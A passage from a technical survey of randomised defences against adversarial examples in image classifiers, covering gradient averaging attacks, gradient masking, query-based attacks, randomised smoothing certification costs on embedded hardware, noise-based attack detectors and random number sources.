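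Attackers can partly replace averaging by taking more steps. If the gradient hardly changes over 25 small steps of one draw each, a pixel value's net movement is in the right direction about 79% of the time, compared with 84% for one step that averages 25 draws. Attacks with hundreds of steps can therefore succeed with only ten draws per step.

Averaging works best when the gradients from different draws point in similar directions, which Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *DRIFT*, call gradient consensus. Their defence puts four small filters in front of a frozen classifier and trains them so that the gradients through different filters diverge. If each pass uses one filter, the attacker can compute all four gradients and average them exactly, but the gradients still conflict. If they are perpendicular and equal in length, a small L2 step along their average raises the loss for each filter half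 as fast as a step of the same size aimed at that filter alone. DRIFT kept 74.3% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255, but in that test the attacker did not know about the filters. Guesmi and Shafique also report that DRIFT did better against EOT than earlier defences.

### Who pays for the averaging

Suppose an attack takes 20 steps with 100 noise draws each, or 2,000 gradients. If a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, the attack needs the equivalent of 6,000 forward passes. A camera running at 30 fps does that many in 200 seconds, and the defender has to generate new noise for every frame for as long as the camera is in use. Even 10,000 draws per step would take only as much compute as about five and a half hours of the camera's operation. That is practical for a patch that the attacker optimises once, offline, and then prints many times.

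A perturbation that fits only one image is less useful against live video, because the attacker would need a new one for each frame. Sharad and colleagues therefore think randomised classifiers may be safe where the attacker must work in real time or can make only small changes. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, reject artificial limits on the attacker's computing power. In their view, making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defence more robust. Their view is more realistic for stored images and printed patches.

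### The evaluations of 2018 and 2020

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven depended on making gradients hard to use. Their attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. The other two defences used adversarial training, and their claims held up.

Random resizing and padding was one of the six. Athalye and colleagues drew new patterns at every step instead of using the designers' fixed set of 21, and accuracy fell to zero. The original test of stochastic activation pruning, which randomly drops small activations, used a single gradient step. Averaging ten draws per step reduced accuracy to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031, or about 8/255. The attackers also had to fix a numerical problem, because the defence divides by probabilities that can be very close to zero.

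Guo and colleagues, who designed another of the six, had combined random changes to the image with operations that have no useful gradient, such as rebuilding it from patches of clean images. Attacking this defence also required backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real operation on the forward pass but uses a smooth substitute to compute the gradient. If the operation returns an image close to its input, the substitute can be the identity function.

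By 2020 nearly all new defences were tested against adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still defeated all thirteen defences they studied in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, although several kept some robustness. The table lists results for randomised defences in the two evaluations. "Before" is accuracy under the designers' own strongest attack, or a reproduction of it.

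| Defence | Data set | Before | After | Attacked by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Guo and colleagues' random transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Mixup Inference | CIFAR-10 | about 57% | 43.9% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| ME-Net | CIFAR-10 | 35% | 15% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 32% | Tramèr and colleagues |

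Mixup Inference blends the input with 15 randomly chosen images, one at a time, and averages the network's outputs. Its designers tested it by running several separate attacks and averaging the finished perturbations, which doesn't help much if each attack has followed bad gradients. Tramèr and colleagues computed the gradient through all 15 blends at every step, so the defence's own averaging stabilised the gradient. Their attack left the network with 43.9% accuracy, only 1.4 points higher than the same network without the defence.

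ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. Its designers restarted their attack many times, but each step relied on one random draw. Averaging each step over 40 draws lowered accuracy to 15% for the standard version and 32% for the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training alone gives the same kind of network more than 40%. Tramèr and colleagues think the defence made adversarial training less effective because the attack used in training was too weak to cope with the noise.

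Averaging also fails if the attacker optimises the wrong quantity. One of the thirteen defences, *The Odds are Odd*, adds noise to the image and rejects it if the class scores change suspiciously. Its designers had tested it using EOT with the standard loss, which produces unusually confident mistakes that the defence can detect. Tramèr and colleagues instead made the attack image's scores resemble those of a clean image from another class. Combined with EOT, their attack fooled the classifier every time and was never detected, whereas the designers had reported a detection rate of 71.4%.

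### Gradient masking and its warning signs

A defence causes gradient masking if attackers cannot get useful gradients from it, even though adversarial examples still exist nearby. Athalye and colleagues distinguish three causes: operations with missing or incorrect gradients, randomness at test time, and very long computations in which gradients shrink to nothing or grow out of control. They list five warning signs:

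- a one-step attack does better than an iterative one;
- a black-box attack does better than a white-box attack;
- an attack with no limit on the perturbation fails to reach 100% success;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss;
- a larger budget does not increase the attack's success.

The first sign appeared in the previous section, where random weight sampling was less accurate against the one-step attack than against 20-step PGD. Thermometer encoding, a deterministic defence that turns each pixel value into a row of zeros and ones, showed the second sign. With adversarial training, it was 80% accurate against its designers' white-box attack but 67% accurate against examples made on another network. A better white-box attack reduced its accuracy to 30%.

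Another deterministic defence, based on error-correcting codes, had nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale. That budget is large enough to turn any image into uniform grey, so the attack must have been failing. Tramèr and colleagues traced the problem to numerically unstable logarithms and removed them. This change and a few standard improvements cut accuracy at a budget of 0.031 from the reported 57% to under 5%.

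A defence can show none of the five signs and still mask its gradients, as Athalye and colleagues acknowledge. Masking doesn't require randomness either. In the defence k-Winners-Take-All, each layer keeps only its largest activations, so the loss jumps when the set of kept activations changes. The gradient describes the loss between jumps but not the jumps themselves. To attack this defence, Tramèr and colleagues averaged gradients over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image at each of 100 steps. Accuracy fell from 13.1% to 0% for the network without adversarial training and from 50.0% to 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

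Because this attack smooths over such jumps, it would better test the defence, described in the previous section, that computes only the most important activations exactly. It also shows that computing 20,000 gradients per step is feasible on CIFAR-10, far more than the 30 draws used against DIGN.

### What a sound test reports

A robustness figure means little without the perturbation budget and norm, the number of steps, restarts and random draws per step, and what the attacker knows. Tests of a randomised defence should assume the attacker knows everything except the random numbers. Athalye and colleagues ran each attack until it converged, which took between 100 and 10,000 steps.

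The report should also show how accuracy changes as the number of draws rises, preferably by factors of ten, because a small increase can be misleading. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.02, going from 5 draws to 30 raises the share of correct signs only from 52% to 54%, so accuracy would barely change even though 10,000 draws might break the defence. A flat curve is more convincing if it extends well beyond the number of draws needed to average out the measured spread of the gradients.

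With restarts, a weak perturbation can look strong by luck. If ten restarts each produce an image that fools the model on 20% of draws, and each image is tested once, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89%. The tester might count that image as a success, though it still works only 20% of the time. Testing the chosen image again on new draws corrects this. Athalye and colleagues also applied a rule that counts an attack as successful only if the model is wrong ten times out of ten. An image that fools the model on 90% of draws passes that test only 35% of the time. Random resizing and padding still had 0% accuracy under this rule, and stochastic activation pruning had less than 10%.

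### Attackers who can only send queries

Small amounts of noise are more useful against an attacker who sees only the model's outputs. Score-based attacks use the score for each class, while decision-based attacks use only the predicted label and usually need many more queries. Some score-based attacks, such as NES, estimate the gradient by adding small random perturbations to the image and measuring how the score changes. Others, such as Square, try random changes and keep those that lower the score of the correct class.

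Both kinds compare two answers from the model. Let μ be the size of the attacker's probe and ν the size of the noise that the defender adds to each query. If the score is locally linear with gradient g, the measured difference is

μ g·u + ν g·(v₁ − v₂)

where u is the attacker's random direction and v₁ and v₂ are the defender's two noise draws. The signal-to-noise ratio is μ/(√2 ν). With μ = 0.001 and ν = 0.02 it is about 0.035, and the measured change has the right sign only 51% of the time. The attacker would have to average about 800 pairs of queries to reach a ratio of 1. A white-box attacker facing the same locally linear model has no such problem, because the gradient is g whatever the noise.

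Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, tested this idea against eight attacks and concluded that small noise neutralises most of them with almost no loss of accuracy or speed. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, consider that too optimistic, because an attacker can use larger probes. When the probe size μ and the noise size ν were both 0.01, NES almost never failed on CIFAR-10. But larger probes give a cruder estimate of the gradient. On ImageNet, raising μ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased NES's failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%.

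The attacker can also repeat each query and average the answers. With ν = 0.02 on CIFAR-10 and a fixed limit of 10,000 queries, ten repetitions lowered Square's failure rate from 30.1% to 12.1%. The failure rate of NES, with a probe of 0.001, fell only from 48.4% to 44.3%, since every repetition leaves fewer queries for new steps. With ten times the query limit, NES still failed on 34.2% of images. Qin and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the attacker's error that stays above zero however many answers the attacker averages. They conclude that averaging has limited value, but an upper bound does not prove that the error itself stays high.

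In a later test against a larger network, the attacker could choose the best probe size and number of repetitions. Noise of 0.02 made NES fail on only 5% of images and Square on 11.6%, and it lowered clean accuracy from 96.6% to 93.6%. Retraining on noisy images allowed noise of 0.05, which raised the failure rates to 51.6% for NES and 37.8% for Square, with clean accuracy of 92.4%. Combining the noise with adversarial training worked best. Square then failed on 73.0% of images, compared with 49.9% for adversarial training alone, but the combination lowered clean accuracy by about two points.

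### When the attacker can simply try again

Randomness also lets an attacker submit the same image repeatedly until the model makes a mistake. Tramèr and colleagues found that one defence misclassified unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time. At those rates, an attacker has a 90% chance of getting at least one error in 22 to 45 attempts, without perturbing the image.

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) concludes that randomness can make a defence more vulnerable to repeated attempts and is often unnecessary for its robustness. Standard robust accuracy may not reveal this weakness. Suppose one model always fails on the same 30% of attacked images, while another has a 30% chance of failing on any attacked image at each attempt. Both have a robust accuracy of 70%. After ten attempts per image, the attacker has still fooled the first model on 30%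 of images, but has fooled the second at least once on 97%. The paper recommends avoiding randomness where possible and otherwise also testing a deterministic version of the defence.

How much repetition helps an attacker depends on their goal. One mistake may be enough to get a forbidden image past an upload filter. An attacker trying to hide from a camera needs the detector to fail on nearly every frame, so repeated noise draws favour the defender. If a patch works on 90% of draws and each frame gets new noise, it has a 4% chance of working on 30 frames in a row.

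### Changing the scores but not the label

*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, July 2026) avoids the problem of lucky mistakes by leaving the predicted label unchanged. The defence multiplies all the logits, the raw class scores, by one random positive number m. This changes the ratio of two class probabilities from p₁/p₂ to (p₁/p₂)ᵐ. If two classes have probabilities of 60% and 40%, the 60% becomes 55% at m = 0.5 and 98% at m = 10. The order of the classes never changes, so accuracy does not fall, but the reported confidence becomes less reliable. The average calibration error, the gap between confidence and actual accuracy, rose from 2.7% to 4.0% when m ranged from 0.5 to 10.

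Dashtbani and colleagues tested the defence on CIFAR-10 against a Square attack that repeated each query and averaged the answers. The table gives the attack's success rate. The runs with 1 to 10 repetitions used 2,000 images and at most 1,000 steps, and the other runs used 1,000 images.

| Repetitions per query | Scaling, m from 0.5 to 10 | Scaling, m from 0.5 to 1,000 | Input noise, ν = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
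| 1 | 40.5% | 36.3% | 57.0% |
| 5 | 50.5% | 41.2% | 67.2% |
| 10 | 55.5% | 42.5% | 74.2% |
| 25 | 62.5% | 75.7% | 94.9% |
| 50 | 72.2% | 70.1% | 91.4% |
| 100 | 74.1% | 73.2% | 84.9% |

Scaling holds up better than input noise throughout, but averaging still roughly doubles the attack's success. The decline for input noise after 25 repetitions probably comes from the limit of 10,000 queries, which allows only 100 steps at 100 repetitions each. In a separate test, raising the query limit from 1,000 to 10,000 increased the success rate only from 51.3% to 56.4% for the narrower range of m. Dashtbani and colleagues interpret this small increase as robustness, but the results with averaging suggest that the attack in that test used its extra queries badly.

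An attacker may not need to average at all, because multiplying the logits by m doesn't change the ratio of the gaps between them. For example, logits of 5, 3 and 1 have gaps of 2 and 4 below the top class. Multiplying them by 7 gives gaps of 14 and 28, and the ratio is still one half. The ratio reaches zero when the top two logits are equal. An attacker who sees the scaled logits, as the paper's threat model allows, could therefore remove the randomness from a single answer and minimise the ratio. Sufficiently precise probabilities would also work, since their logarithms have the same gaps as the logits. The paper's adaptive attack averages outputs and does not use this ratio.

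In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (October 2026), Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues propose a deterministic alternative. Because attackers can average over random outputs, this defence returns the same misleading scores every time. It keeps the top label and limits the total change to the probabilities. Within that limit, it chooses scores that make the attacker's estimated gradient point as far as possible from the gradient that would help the attack. They report that it resists four query attacks better than earlier defences, with no loss of clean accuracy, and that it also works against adaptive attacks.

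Averaging cannot remove a consistent bias, but an attacker who knows the rule behind it may work around it. An older deterministic defence, AAA, reshapes the scores so that the attacker's loss rises and falls like a sine wave. Dashtbani and colleagues modified the Square attack to reverse direction after ten unsuccessful steps, and its success rate against AAA rose from 45.8% to 81.4%. A version of AAA that reverses the slope is even easier to defeat, because the attacker can go the opposite way. Gradient confusion could have a similar weakness wherever the false gradient is nearly opposite to the true one.

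Random scaling and gradient confusion do not hinder a decision-based attack, because they leave the label unchanged, and a white-box attacker can bypass both and attack the underlying network. Random scaling requires only one multiplication per class. Gradient confusion needs the gradients of the network's outputs with respect to the image, so each answer requires backward passes as well as a forward pass, which would be a lot of computation for an embedded board.

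## Running the network several times per image

A defender can also average over the noise by running each image through the network several times with fresh random numbers. The simplest method is to take a vote across the passes, which gives a steadier label than one noisy pass. With enough passes, the defender may also be able to prove that no perturbation below a certain size would change the result. The noise-layer networks described earlier add up several passes too, but without any proof. Extra passes can also help detect attacks. The defender compares a noisy answer with a noise-free one and rejects the image if they differ too much.

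### PixelDP

Differential privacy adds enough noise to published statistics about a database that one person's record barely changes the distribution of the answers. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018) applies the same mathematics to images, in a defence called PixelDP. A noise layer near the start of the network adds random numbers whose standard deviation is proportional to both L, the attack size that the network should withstand, and the sensitivity of the layers before the noise. Sensitivity is the most the output of those layers can change per unit of change in the image. If an attacker changes the image by up to L, the average score of each class can then change by only a limited amount. Training has to limit the sensitivity, because the optimiser would otherwise enlarge the early weights until the noise had little effect.

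With the paper's privacy settings, a label is safe if its average score exceeds 7.4 times the runner-up's score by more than 0.19. If the top two classes' scores add up to 1, the winner therefore needs just over 0.90.

No formula gives a deep network's average score over the noise, so PixelDP estimates it by running the network on repeated random draws of noise and allows for the sampling error. Certifying a prediction typically took 300 draws and 0.42 seconds, 42 times as long as a single pass. Choosing a label without a certificate took about 25 draws and three times as long as a single pass. The time grew more slowly than the number of draws because the graphics processor handled many noisy copies at once. For example, ten draws took only twice as long as one. An embedded board has less spare capacity, so its slowdown would probably be closer to the number of draws.

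For ImageNet, PixelDP adds the noise in a small, separate autoencoder placed in front of Inception-v3. With L = 0.1, clean accuracy fell from 77.5% to 68.3%. For 59% of the images, the predicted label was correct and certified against L2 changes of up to 0.09.

### Randomised smoothing

Cohen and colleagues obtained much larger certified distances from a simpler procedure, randomised smoothing, which is the majority vote over noisy copies discussed earlier. Suppose that, under Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the network gives the winning label to a noisy copy with probability at least p, where p is more than one half. The result of the vote then stays the same for every perturbation with an L2 length below

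R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ.

The proof shows that, among all classifiers with the same p, the easiest to fool has a flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation. If that boundary is at distance m, the linear formula gives p = Φ(m/σ), so m = σΦ⁻¹(p). Every classifier with the same p therefore resists perturbations smaller than m, but p alone can't guarantee a larger radius, because the boundary might be flat.

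The guarantee does not depend on how the attacker finds the perturbation, so averaging gradients over any number of draws cannot defeat it. But it means only that the label will stay the same, and that label may already be wrong. On ImageNet, 49% of test images had a label that was both correct and certified at a radius of 0.5. The share fell to 37% at 1.0 and 19% at 2.0, even with the best σ for each radius.

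An L2 radius of this size also gives little protection against patches. A 50 × 50 patch that changes every value by half its range changes the image by an L2 distance of about 43. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate stronger noise, which allows larger radii, but the patch's distance is more than ten times this radius.

### What a certificate costs

The defender doesn't know p and has to estimate it from the votes. Cohen and colleagues use 100 passes to guess the winning class, then count its votes in a fresh set of n passes and calculate a lower confidence bound on p. The bound may be too high with probability at most α, which they set to 0.001. If all n passes agree, the bound is α^(1/n), because a class with probability p wins n times in a row with probability pⁿ. The largest radius that n passes can certify is therefore

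R = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n))

The table gives this radius for σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001. The last column shows the result when only 90% of the passes agree.

| Passes | Radius if all agree | Radius if 90% agree |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0015 | none |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 1.23 | 0.56 |
| 10,000 | 1.60 | 0.61 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 | 0.63 |

Ten unanimous passes only show that p is at least 50.1%, and nine are too few to certify any radius. More passes keep enlarging the certified radius when the votes are unanimous, though each tenfold increase adds less. With 90% agreement, going beyond 1,000 passes gains little, because even an infinite number would only certify a radius of 0.64.

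Certifying one ImageNet image with 100,000 passes took 110 seconds on an RTX 2080 Ti, a desktop graphics card. Taking a vote without computing a radius is much faster, at 0.15 seconds for 100 passes, but the procedure abstains if the vote is too close. It abstained on 12% of ImageNet images with 100 passes and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can force an abstention by perturbing the image until the vote is nearly tied, which is possible even slightly inside the certified radius.

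Embedded boards have time for far fewer passes. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) timed 100,000 passes per image on CIFAR-10. ResNet-110 took 91.8 seconds per image on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA board, or about 0.9 milliseconds per pass. The much smaller SqueezeNet took 690.9 seconds on a Raspberry Pi 4, or about 6.9 milliseconds per pass. At 30 fps, the Jetson would have time for 36 passes per frame and the Raspberry Pi for four. Thirty-six passes certify a radius of about 0.47 if they all agree, but four are too few to certify any radius. Each pass would take longer in a detector, because its input images are far larger.

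### Reducing the number of passes

Certification still typically takes tens or hundreds of thousands of passes through the network, according to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025). *LipNeXt* (2026) calls this much computation prohibitive and argues that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is too high for security-critical uses. It instead proposes a network whose outputs provably change only slowly with the input, so certification needs no sampling.

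The easiest way to reduce the number of passes is to accept a smaller radius. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, found that using one or two orders of magnitude fewer samples usually shrinks the radius by about 20%. The table above is roughly consistent with this. When all votes agree, going from 100,000 passes to 10,000 shrinks the radius by 16%, and going to 1,000 shrinks it by 36%. When only 90% agree, going to 1,000 shrinks it by 12%.

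A defender who only wants to know whether a particular radius holds can also stop early. For a radius of 0.5 at σ = 0.5, p has to exceed 84%, and 40 unanimous passes are enough to show that. But checking an ordinary confidence bound after every pass and stopping as soon as it is high enough makes a false certificate too likely. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, uses bounds that hold after all passes simultaneously, so stopping early doesn't weaken the statistical guarantee. One version places imaginary bets on the next vote, at odds that would be fair if p had a given value, and rules that value out once the bets have won enough. On CIFAR-10, deciding whether a radius of 0.5 held took an average of 531 passes, compared with 1,976 for an earlier adaptive method. At a radius of 2, the averages were 2,130 and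 4,623.

Two methods from 2026 need no noisy passes when the system is in use, but their guarantees are weaker than they look. In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) train a second network, the surrogate, to predict from the clean image how the noisy votes would divide. They train it on the results of 10,000 noisy passes on every training image. They then use a separate calibration set to determine how much to subtract from the surrogate's predictions so that these rarely overstate p. On four data sets, the share of images with a correct, certified label was at most 0.84 percentage points lower than with 10,000 real passes. The method saves more computation than its setup required after 50,000 to 100,000 images, about as many as in the training set. A 30 fps camera produces 100,000 frames in under an hour.

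However, the main comparison allows each certificate a 25% chance of failing, for both the surrogate and the real votes. The calibration also assumes that future images resemble the calibration set, but attackers have no reason to choose images that do. More importantly, the certificate applies to the vote, which the system no longer runs. The answer for an altered image comes from the surrogate, an ordinary network that PGD can attack directly.

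Lin and colleagues use one pass and its derivatives to approximate how noise would change the class scores. They treat the network as linear around the image, so Gaussian noise in the pixels becomes Gaussian noise in the scores. They then draw 100,000 samples from a matching distribution over the class probabilities, which takes far less computation than running the network. Certification time fell from 91.8 to 2.8 seconds on the Jetson and from 690.9 to 1.4 seconds on the Raspberry Pi. Both times are still much too slow for video, even with CIFAR-10's tiny images.

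The accuracy results cast doubt on these certificates. With σ = 0.5 and a network that had not trained on noisy images, ordinary smoothing gave a correct, certified label for only 8.4% of CIFAR-10 images, even at radius zero. The reported figure for the new method was 85.4%, for a network trained in the same way. The theorem needs a lower bound on the real network's votes, and those votes were mostly wrong or undecided. Noise of this strength moves a CIFAR-10 image by a distance of about 28, so the linear approximation is probably far off, and the certified radii should not count as guarantees. Early stopping seems the better choice because it keeps the original guarantee and still cut the time per CIFAR-10 image from 9.8 to 1.2 seconds on an A100 data-centre processor. The linear approximation took 0.7 seconds.

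### Detecting attacks by disagreement

Voting takes so many passes because the defender has to measure a probability precisely. Noticing that an answer is unstable may take only two.

An early version of the idea, from *Feature Squeezing* (2017), simplifies the image without using randomness, for instance by smoothing it or reducing the number of colour levels, and compares the network's predictions before and after. Clean images should give similar predictions, so a large difference suggests an attack. A follow-up, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), reports a detection accuracy of 98.8% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 87.5% on CIFAR-10.

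The original paper claims accurate detection only for attackers who do not adapt. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) showed that existing attacks, run at stronger settings, could evade the detector with little visible distortion. Stronger attacks push the image further past the decision boundary, so simplifying it slightly no longer changes the network's answer.

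### HASI

HASI, a defence from Samavatian, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *HASI*, addresses this problem by using more noise when the network is more confident. It processes an image as follows:

1. It runs the network without noise and records the class probabilities.
2. It sets the noise level according to the confidence of that answer.
3. It runs the network again, with noise in the weights.
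4. It adds up the absolute differences between the two lists of probabilities, which gives their L1 distance.
5. It accepts the image if the distance is very small and flags it if the distance is very large.
6. If the distance lies in between, it makes another noisy pass and compares the average distance with a second pair of thresholds, which are closer together.

The L1 distance runs from 0 for identical answers to 2 for completely different ones. If the clean pass gives two classes 90% and 10%, and the noisy pass gives them 60% and 40%, the distance is 0.6.

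Using the same noise level for every image does not work well. In tests on VGG16, an older ImageNet classifier, weak noise produced nearly the same distances for clean and attacked images, and strong noise raised both. Confident answers usually lie further from the decision boundary, so a confidently classified clean image can tolerate more noise, and a strong attack needs more noise to reveal it. Samavatian and colleagues explain the result by saying that attacked images sit in small, isolated pockets. Boundary measurements by Paiton and colleagues contradict this explanation, but the method only requires that noise changes the answer more for attacked images than for clean images with the same confidence.

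HASI detected on average 86% of attacked images on VGG16 and 88% on ResNet-50, across a range of Carlini–Wagner attacks and the related EAD attacks. It wrongly flagged 6% of clean images. Feature squeezing detected 55% of attacked images on VGG16 and 79% on ResNet-50, and wrongly flagged 6% and 3% of clean images. The difference was largest for attacks tuned to produce very confident mistakes. HASI detected 93% of the images from one such EAD attack on VGG16, while feature squeezing detected 4%.

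A false positive rate of 6% is high for video. At 30 fps, it means nearly two false alarms per second on average, probably in bursts because consecutive frames look alike. The system also needs a safe way to handle rejected frames.

In software on a graphics processor, HASI took 14 to 20 times as long as the unprotected network according to the paper's abstract, or 6 to 20 times according to its results section. Samavatian and colleagues also built an accelerator for HASI on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure. On that accelerator, HASI took 1.58 to 2 times as long as the unprotected network.

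### DNNShield and random weight dropping

*DNNShield* (Samavatian, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022) develops the design further. It reports the same detection rates as HASI, but explains the noise in more detail and tests alternatives. The noise comes from ignoring some of the network's weights. Dropping weights purely at random wrongly flagged more than 90% of clean images, because losing a few large weights can by itself change the answer. DNNShield therefore drops the smallest weights first. For each filter, a small block of weights that detects one pattern, it picks a random fraction of weights to drop, between zero and a maximum that depends on confidence. It then looks up the matching threshold in a precomputed table and ignores every weight below it.

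More than 80% of clean images needed only one noisy pass, and fewer than 10% needed more than two. With a limit of four noisy passes, clean images therefore average at most about 1.4, plus the clean pass. A real-time system has to allow for the worst case, which is five passes in total, or nine if the limit is eight. If the distance is still between the thresholds at the limit, DNNShield accepts the image, so an attacker can succeed by keeping the distance in that range, without imitating a clean image perfectly.

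Graphics processors rarely benefit from ignoring weights, because their speed comes from large groups of threads carrying out the same operation on neighbouring numbers. If the missing weights are scattered, some threads in a group sit idle while the others finish. Software and chips for sparse networks, in which many weights are zero, avoid this by packing the remaining weights together and dividing them evenly once, before the network goes into use. DNNShield ignores a different set of weights on every pass, so it would have to repeat the packing each time.

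The measured slowdown on an RTX 2060 graphics card was even larger than for HASI, at 15 to 25 times. Samavatian and colleagues attribute it mainly to the random number generator, which their program calls separately for each filter. VGG16 has only 4,224 convolutional filters, so it needs few random numbers. The delay probably comes from starting thousands of tiny jobs, and drawing all the numbers in one call might remove much of it. On an ordinary processor, where small jobs start faster, the slowdown was 2.4 to 4.5 times, although the network itself ran far more slowly.

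To handle the changing weights, DNNShield's software first groups filters that have about the same number of weights left, so that they finish together. The accelerator then uses a list of the remaining weights to skip ahead to the inputs they need. In the paper's four-filter example, this raises the number of useful multiplications per clock cycle from 2 to 3.5. Run time was 1.53 times the baseline for ResNet-50 and 2 times for VGG16. Support for skipping weights reduced run time by only 15% to 30%, so most of the remaining overhead comes from the repeated passes. Total power rose by about 4%, which together with the longer run time raises the energy per image by roughly 60% to 110%.

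### Attacks designed to fool the detector

For the adaptive test of HASI and DNNShield, Samavatian and colleagues chose a clean image xₜ from another class and made the attacked image x′ produce similar class probabilities. The attack minimises

c·f(x′, t) + β‖y(x′) − y(xₜ)‖₁ + ‖x′ − x‖₂²

where f is the loss for the target class t, y gives the class probabilities and x is the original image. A larger β puts more weight on imitating the clean image.

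| β | VGG16: L2 change | VGG16: detected | ResNet-50: L2 change | ResNet-50: detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 3.9 | 99% | 2.7 | 100% |
| 0.001 | 2.5 | 99% | 1.4 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 10.1 | 95% | 8.5 | 84% |
| 0.1 | 41.6 | 81% | 47.0 | 39% |

The strongest attack cut detection on ResNet-50 to 39%, but it needed an L2 distortion of 47. This is equivalent to shifting every value in a 224 × 224 image by about 31 brightness levels, and it left visible artefacts. The attack also fooled the undefended ResNet-50 on only 31% of images. Overall, about 19% of attempts both fooled the network and escaped detection. With β = 0.01, the attack always fooled the network and escaped detection in 16% of attempts, with less than a fifth of the distortion.

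The defence is probably weaker than these tests suggest. The distortion is an average over randomly chosen target images, and some targets needed much less, so an attacker could try many and keep the one that needs the least. The attack also imitates the output of the clean pass, while the detector measures how much the output changes under noise. Samavatian and colleagues tried adding noise at each step of the attack, as in EOT, and report that the attack did not converge. But dropping weights doesn't block the gradient with respect to the image, so the attack may have failed only because it used too few draws. Tramèr and colleagues defeated *The Odds are Odd*, another noise-based detector, by combining the same kind of imitation with EOT.

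*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) describes a more direct attack, aimed at detectors that compare a network's answers before and after small changes to the image, such as rotation or blur. At each step, the attack also runs the network on the changed copies and penalises any difference from the original in label or confidence. The equivalent test for DNNShield would minimise the average L1 distance over many random sets of dropped weights, together with the attacker's usual loss.

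### Disagreement without random noise

The two answers can also come from different networks, instead of from one network run with different noise. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares the outputs of models that perform different tasks on the same image. An adaptive attacker who gave nearly all the weight to keeping the outputs consistent lowered the detector's AUC only to 0.95. AUC is the probability that the detector rates a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one. A detector with a high AUC can still miss many attacks at the very low false positive rates that video requires. The approach makes most sense in a system that already runs several models, such as a vehicle, because the additional answers then require almost no extra computation.

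*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) detects adversarial images in a single pass by looking for inconsistencies between consecutive layers of the network. It calibrates the detector on clean images alone and tests it against adaptive attacks, including at low false positive rates. The method adds little computation, but the software has to read the activations between layers, and many models on embedded boards return only their final output.

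## Where the random numbers come from

A noise defence needs random numbers that are fresh for every image and that an attacker cannot predict. The numbers reach the network in four steps. A source supplies initial unpredictability, a generator turns it into a long stream of bits, a formula converts the bits into Gaussian values, and the system delivers those values to the processor that holds the image or the activations.

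### From a seed to Gaussian noise

A pseudorandom number generator (PRNG) is an algorithm that computes a long sequence from a short starting value, the seed. The same seed always gives the same sequence. A true random number generator (TRNG) is a circuit that measures physical noise, such as fluctuations in current, so nobody can recompute its output.

Most computers combine the two. According to *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026), Unix-like operating systems collect unpredictable measurements, such as thermal noise and the timing of key presses, and use them to seed a cryptographically secure PRNG. No practical algorithm can tell the output of such a generator from true randomness. Programs read it through /dev/urandom. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, normally takes only a seed from there and then runs a faster generator, Mersenne Twister on the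 main processor or Philox on a graphics processor. Philox passes a counter through a cipher that its designers deliberately weakened for speed, according to *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023).

These generators produce uniform numbers, for which every value is equally likely. The Box–Muller method turns two independent uniform numbers between 0 and 1, u₀ and u₁, into a Gaussian one:

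z = √(−2 ln u₀) · cos(2πu₁)

Replacing the cosine with a sine gives a second Gaussian number from the same pair. Multiplying z by σ sets the noise level. The number of bits mostly affects the rare large values. If u₀ has 16 bits, its smallest non-zero value is 2⁻¹⁶ and z never exceeds 4.7 in magnitude. With 8 bits the limit is 3.3, which a true Gaussian exceeds roughly once in a thousand draws.

### What reading a hardware generator involves

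A program usually gets numbers from a TRNG through the operating system's driver. The driver waits until the circuit has new bits ready, reads them from a hardware register a few bytes at a time, and copies them into the program's memory. If the network runs on a separate accelerator, the numbers may have to be copied again. Some processors have an instruction that reads a built-in generator without going through the driver, but it still returns only one number at a time.

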